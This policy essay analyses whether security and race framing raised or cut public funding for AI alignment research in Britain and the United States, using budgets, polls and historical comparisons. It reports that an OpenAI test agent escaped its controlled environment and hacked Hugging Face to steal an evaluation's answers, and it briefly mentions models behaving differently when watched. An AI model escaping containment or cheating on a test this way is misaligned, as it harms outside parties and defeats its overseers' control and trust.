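Alignment research most resembles seismology when a security agency needs to understand the same thing as the researchers. An officer who wants to know whether an AI agent will pursue the wrong target has much the same question as an alignment researcher, and DARPA's AI Forge program pays for work on it. Testing whether a model can help somebody break into a network is closer to studying anthrax, because the problem is serious but the scientific benefit is narrower. NIAID argued that research on dangerous bacteria also reveals mechanisms that other bacteria share. Security testers could similarly argue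 that their methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities have wider uses, but the benefit to alignment would be indirect.

Public money for alignment is also scarce, as it was for seismology before 1960, so a security program has little to displace. NIAID had a $2 billion research budget before the anthrax attacks, and its grantees had far more to lose. A security program could still draw researchers away from alignment, though. When NIAID considered whether biodefense was attracting scientists from other work, it replied that they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease. That answer is less reassuring in a field with few experienced researchers. If a government hires an interpretability specialist to run cyber tests, alignment research loses that specialist even if all the funding is new.

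Openness was easier for seismologists than it is for AI researchers, because no company owned what seismologists studied and giving a foreign university a copy of a seismic record revealed few secrets. Developers own most of the leading AI models, and CAISI was reportedly under orders in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations. Researchers with defense grants may be able to publish a method but not share the model they tested it on. Openly downloadable models avoid this problem, though they are usually some months behind the best ones.

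Vela Uniform also had the advantage that ARPA could set off an explosion of known size at a known time and check whether the instruments identified it correctly. Alignment researchers can run this kind of check only with faults they have planted themselves, such as TrojAI's backdoors. They also have to worry that a model will behave differently because it is being watched, a problem seismologists don't have with earthquakes.

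Alignment research differs from 1950s physics in who pays for it. An academic physicist who disliked military money in 1954 had almost no other source of funding, whereas companies and foundations, such as the one behind Resolution, pay for much of today's alignment research. Kevles's objection still applies, because those donors and companies had their own ideas about which alignment problems mattered. Security agencies are therefore joining a field that other patrons had already shaped.

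Alignment research has a stated aim, so critics can ask whether a defense program helps to meet it. That is a firmer standard than Forman had for physics, because critics don't have to imagine what the field would have looked like without any patrons.

The hardest lesson from seismology may be about maintenance. The Pentagon paid to build a seismograph network that scientists everywhere relied on, then stopped paying for it when its own needs changed. Any open-source tools from AI Forge's short projects will also need someone to keep them working as models change. These tools are likely to become outdated faster than the seismograph records. Researchers are now applying machine learning to records from the 1960s, which are still useful because the Earth has changed little, but an interpretability tool built for one generation of models may not work on the next.

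## Can the effect of the framing be separated from other causes?

The effect of the framing can be only partly separated from other causes. The order of events rules out some explanations for particular budget decisions, but nobody can tell from the public record how much security language increased or reduced alignment funding.

Measuring the effect of the framing would require knowing what each government would have spent if its officials had spoken only of safety. For Britain, the comparison is a June 2025 Spending Review with the same ministers, economy and AI models, but with the institute still called the AI Safety Institute. The Treasury gave the renamed institute £60 million a year. If it would have given £40 million under the old name, the new name increased funding by £20 million a year, but if it would have given £80 million, the new name reduced funding by £20 million a year.

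The effect is even harder to determine in the American case. CAISI's appropriation stayed at up to $10 million after its name change, so the new name may have had no effect on funding. It may also have preserved the entire appropriation, if the Trump administration would otherwise have closed an office with "safety" in its name.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the framing, because too many other things that could have changed the budget happened in 2025. The "before" period also had some security language, since both institutes were already testing for cyber and weapons risks when they were still called safety institutes.

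Economists often deal with the first problem with a method called difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in a group that didn't receive some treatment from the change in a group that did. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, the difference is the effect of the treatment.

Suppose Britain is the treated country and the United States the untreated one. Britain's annual figure went from £66 million to £60 million, a fall of 9%, and CAISI's ceiling stayed the same:

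−9% − 0% = −9 percentage points

On this calculation, the security label reduced the British institute's budget by 9%. But the American office also changed its name, four months after the British one did. Counting the United States as the treated country and Britain as the untreated one would give an effect of +9 points from the same figures.

A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let *T* be the trend that both countries share, and let *B* and *A* be the effects of the British and American labels:

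(*T* + *B*) − (*T* + *A*) = *B* − *A*

The subtraction removes the shared trend, but also any effect the two labels have in common. If each label had raised its institute's budget by 30%, the result would be zero.

The four months from February to June 2025, when only Britain's institute had a new name, could have provided a fair comparison if the two governments had drawn up new budgets for their institutes in that time, but neither did. Britain's April figure came from a settlement made the previous autumn, and Congress carried the American institute's existing funding forward.

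The result also depends on the end date. If the Treasury spreads its extra £120 million evenly over three years, the British figure for 2027–28 will be 52% above its 2025–26 level. The House's proposed $15 million for CAISI would be a 50% increase. With both increases, the estimated effect would be +2 percentage points instead of −9.

Canada is a poor choice of untreated country, even though it kept "safety" in its institute's name. Its institute's annual funding is due to double, so the same subtraction would give an effect of −109 points, and a name could not plausibly cut a budget by more than 100%. The Canadian institute was only a few months old in February 2025, and new institutes tend to grow. Canadian officials also work with the British institute and hear the same warnings about AI-assisted attacks, so Canada was not truly untreated.

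### What the timing rules out

A cause has to come before its effect, which is a weaker test than a controlled comparison but one the record can support.

| Possible cause | Date | Could have affected | Came too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump takes office** | January 2025 | Both US renamings; 2026 and 2027 requests | CAISI's first $10 million |
| **UK renaming** | February 2025 | June 2025 settlement; October 2026 increase | £66 million for 2025–26 |
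| **US renaming** | June 2025 | 2027 request | CAISI's first $10 million |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | April 2026 | House's proposed $15 million; UK's October 2026 increase | Most of the work on the 2027 request |
| **OpenAI agent's escape** | July 2026 | UK's October 2026 increase | June 2026 executive order; House's proposal |

In the United States, the effect of framing is hard to separate from that of a change of government, because the same new administration chose CAISI's name and its budget requests. The two are easier to separate in Britain, where the same Labour government was in power before and after the February 2025 renaming. The institute's planned funding fell slightly. The large increase came 20 months later under a new prime minister, so its timing fits the change of leader better than the change of name.

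General cuts to science could also hide an effect. In June 2025, the month of the American renaming, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for fiscal 2026, about $628 million less than in 2024. Figures in Gates and Szakal's March 2026 slides show where the cut would have fallen:

- $303 million from one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen
- $175 million from a program that helps manufacturers adopt new technology
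- $150 million from research

A flat budget request for CAISI could therefore have been a form of protection. CAISI's flat appropriation is weaker evidence of special treatment, because Congress largely preserved core research funding across the government in January 2026, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

The administration's other choices suggest that AI as a subject mattered more than the security mission. The 2027 budget request paired a large cut to CISA, the cyberdefense agency, with more spending on AI (Government Executive, *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*, 2026). CISA had already been losing resources for a year when Mythos appeared (Axios, *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, 2026). Yet in July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research,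 even as the White House's science adviser told lawmakers that overall research funding would fall (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

CISA, a security agency that wasn't mainly about AI, lost money, while funding grew for AI research that wasn't mainly about security. These are only two cases, and the administration may have had reasons specific to CISA.

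Company lobbying differs from the other rival causes because it is a steady pressure with no clear starting date, so it can't explain why a budget changed in a particular month. Transformer traces the race framing back through the Biden years, when officials restricted chip exports partly because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage.

Company lobbying could explain why race language and small testing budgets occur together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that in 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. If companies persuaded officials both to use race language and to keep testing voluntary, the language would accompany low spending on testing without causing it.

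### Mythos and the agent that escaped

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, along with a program to help large companies secure critical software. The model's hacking ability got the White House's attention. Within ten days, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was planning to meet Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

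NIST prepared the request to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million before Mythos was released, so the model does not explain the request. A calendar that NIST's Christopher Szakal presented in June 2025 already included deadlines for the 2027 budget. By March 27, 2026, eleven days before Mythos was announced, the Commerce Department had finished its part and the White House was reviewing the request.

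The printed request mentions a notice sent to Congress on April 8, so NIST finished the document just after the announcement. White House officials could have changed the figure in the final days, especially if Anthropic had warned them about the model. But the request lists 34 new positions by grade and salary and sets targets through 2031, which suggests longer planning.

After Mythos, the House committee proposed $12 million less than the administration had requested. The leap in capability and the official attention it attracted were therefore not enough to secure even the requested increase. Mythos more plausibly affected who controlled the testing, since the June executive order put security agencies in charge of it within two months.

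The next shock was closer to what alignment researchers worry about. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the intruder was one of its own AI agents, which it had been testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them.

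The escape can't explain the classified testing that Trump had already ordered in June. The US government had also delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the escape became public, according to DW. The escape could help explain Britain's October increase. In Washington, Casar and other lawmakers called for hearings, an investigation and federal guardrails, but the September stopgap left CAISI's funding rate unchanged.

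### Do security and race wording change opinion?

Researchers can randomly assign security language to survey respondents, but not to governments. The experiments so far have measured support for military AI, regulation or political action, but none has measured support for spending on alignment research.

The most direct test of race wording, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, dates from 2019. Researchers randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups. One group read no article. The other three each read a different article, which said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favor of more military AI and one in favor of cooperation with China.

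The article about staying ahead had no clear effect on either answer. The warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, between 12% and 14% of people in each of the four groups answered "don't know" to that question, so people dropping out of one group can't explain the result.

The design may understate the effect of race language, though, because every respondent, including those who read no article, first saw a statement that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of additional race language.

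*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about different kinds of threat. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk from AI ranked last.

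That ranking suggests that fear of misuse persuades people more easily than fear of the models themselves, which would favor security testing over alignment research. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them raised support more than no message would have. The researchers were also looking for ways to mobilize the public, not to persuade a budget committee.

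AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, comes closer to comparing "safety" with "security". Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, and federal national security testing had 59%. Even if each question went to only half the sample, the 12-point gap would exceed the margin of error, about eight points after allowing for the survey's weighting.

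The two proposals differed in more than that one phrase, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of framing alone. The safety tests had 72% support in both parties, while the national security tests had 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. This suggests that the wording, if it mattered, lowered support in both parties, and by more among Democrats.

Another comparison seems to favor the new name. In January 2025, before either renaming, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people about writing the US AI Safety Institute into law, and 48% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were in favor (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). By June 2026, 66% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats supported authorizing "the federal AI testing office."

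Republican support had risen 18 points and Democratic support 4. The change of label might explain this, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes. In the meantime, a Republican president had taken over the office, Mythos had appeared, and the pollsters had changed both the question and the population they sampled.

Real events may also change how well a frame works. In July and August 2026, Engagious tested messages on small groups of American conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Warnings from AI executives about catastrophic risk did not persuade the conservatives. When Engagious used the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead, both sides found catastrophic risk plausible. These were focus groups without random assignment, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds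 more widely, the question of whether the incident or the threat frame brought in money may have no answer, because the frame persuaded people only once the incident had happened.

### What opinion can show about budgets

Polls show that voters don't see safety and competition as opposites. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at six or higher out of ten. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important. Yet in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The poll was conducted in partnership with SCSP, the think tank that frames AI as a race.

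Most voters keep this preference when a pollster mentions China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The preference also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in all seven countries studied preferred safety to innovation when shown hypothetical rules with randomly varied features.

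These results make it less likely that officials need race language to win public support for safety. They are weak evidence of how much money an agency will get, because respondents could support a rule without giving anything up, and none of these polls included a choice between alignment research and, say, cancer research. The closest question, in the January 2025 poll, described NIST as short of money and was about letting a private foundation support its work. 43% were in favor, 18% were against and 39% were unsure, which suggests that many people had no firm view on how to fund it.

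Officials also often ignore such majorities. A week after Trump signed an order that made testing voluntary, the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred required reviews by 65% to 22%. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that AI ranks low among the public's concerns, and that officials and interest groups have more say over issues voters don't consider urgent. Semafor described a similar gap when it reported on a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and musicians, which found that guardrails were more popular than being ahead of China.

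A better experiment would test the people who influence appropriations. Researchers could describe the same $15 million alignment program to congressional staff, giving each person one of three justifications (safety, misuse or competition with China), and ask how much funding they would recommend. Their recommendations still might not predict how Congress would vote.

### Four interpretations of the record

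Four descriptions of what happened remain plausible, and each has some evidence that the others have trouble explaining.

| Interpretation | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | The UK Treasury added £120 million under the heading "AI Security" | The first UK settlement under the new name was lower, and CAISI's appropriation never rose |
| **Shrinkage** | UK AISI's planned budget fell from £66 million to £60 million a year | UK AISI opened a £15 million alignment fund five months after its renaming |
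| **Changed content at a similar level** | CAISI's ceiling stayed at $10 million while its published work came to focus on Chinese models | The office was already doing security testing under its first name |
| **Relabeling** | Both institutes kept most of their earlier technical work | Britain dropped bias and added a crime team; the US classified some cyber testing |

The claim that security framing shrank funding is the weakest of the four. Supporting it would require an example of alignment research that lost public money because of that framing, and the record of American defense and civilian grants doesn't contain one. The small British cut may reflect only the end of one-off grants.

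The evidence supports growth better than shrinkage, but most of it consists of recent promises. The British increase begins in 2027, Congress hasn't approved the increase for CAISI, and AI Forge hadn't publicly named any funded projects by late November.

CAISI is best described as a case where the content of the work changed, although the framing may not have caused the change. After Mythos, any government would have wanted more cyber testing, whatever it called the office. The British institute's first months under its new name, and probably the American change to CAISSI, look more like relabeling than the move to classified tests does.

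### If security testing counts as alignment research

Whether public funding has grown or shrunk depends partly on whether the count includes security testing as well as alignment research. In practice, a count that includes both has to use the two institutes' whole budgets, because neither publishes its spending by project.

| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| **UK, February 2025 to September 2026** | Up: new alignment fund, later £27 million with private money | Down: £6 million a year less from 2026–27 |
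| **UK, from 2027** | Unknown share of the new money | Up: about £40 million a year more |
| **US, 2025 and 2026** | Little visible change; no named AI Forge grants | Flat: up to $10 million a year, plus any classified money |
| **US, 2027 proposals** | Little for CAISI; AI Forge has no published total | Up: $5 million (House) or $16 million (White House) |

In Britain's first year and a half under the new name, funding rose if only alignment is counted, but fell slightly if security testing is included. The American proposals for 2027 are more favorable under the broader definition, because nearly all of CAISI's proposed increase is for testing. Japan's large increase counts as growth only under the broader definition.

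The OpenAI agent shows why neither definition is fully satisfactory. It broke into another company's systems, so a test that caught this behavior beforehand would have been a security test. But the test would also have been alignment work, because the agent broke in to cheat on an evaluation and nobody had told it to. The most informative count would include tests like this one and exclude ordinary hacking exercises, but it would require project-level budgets, which neither institute has released.
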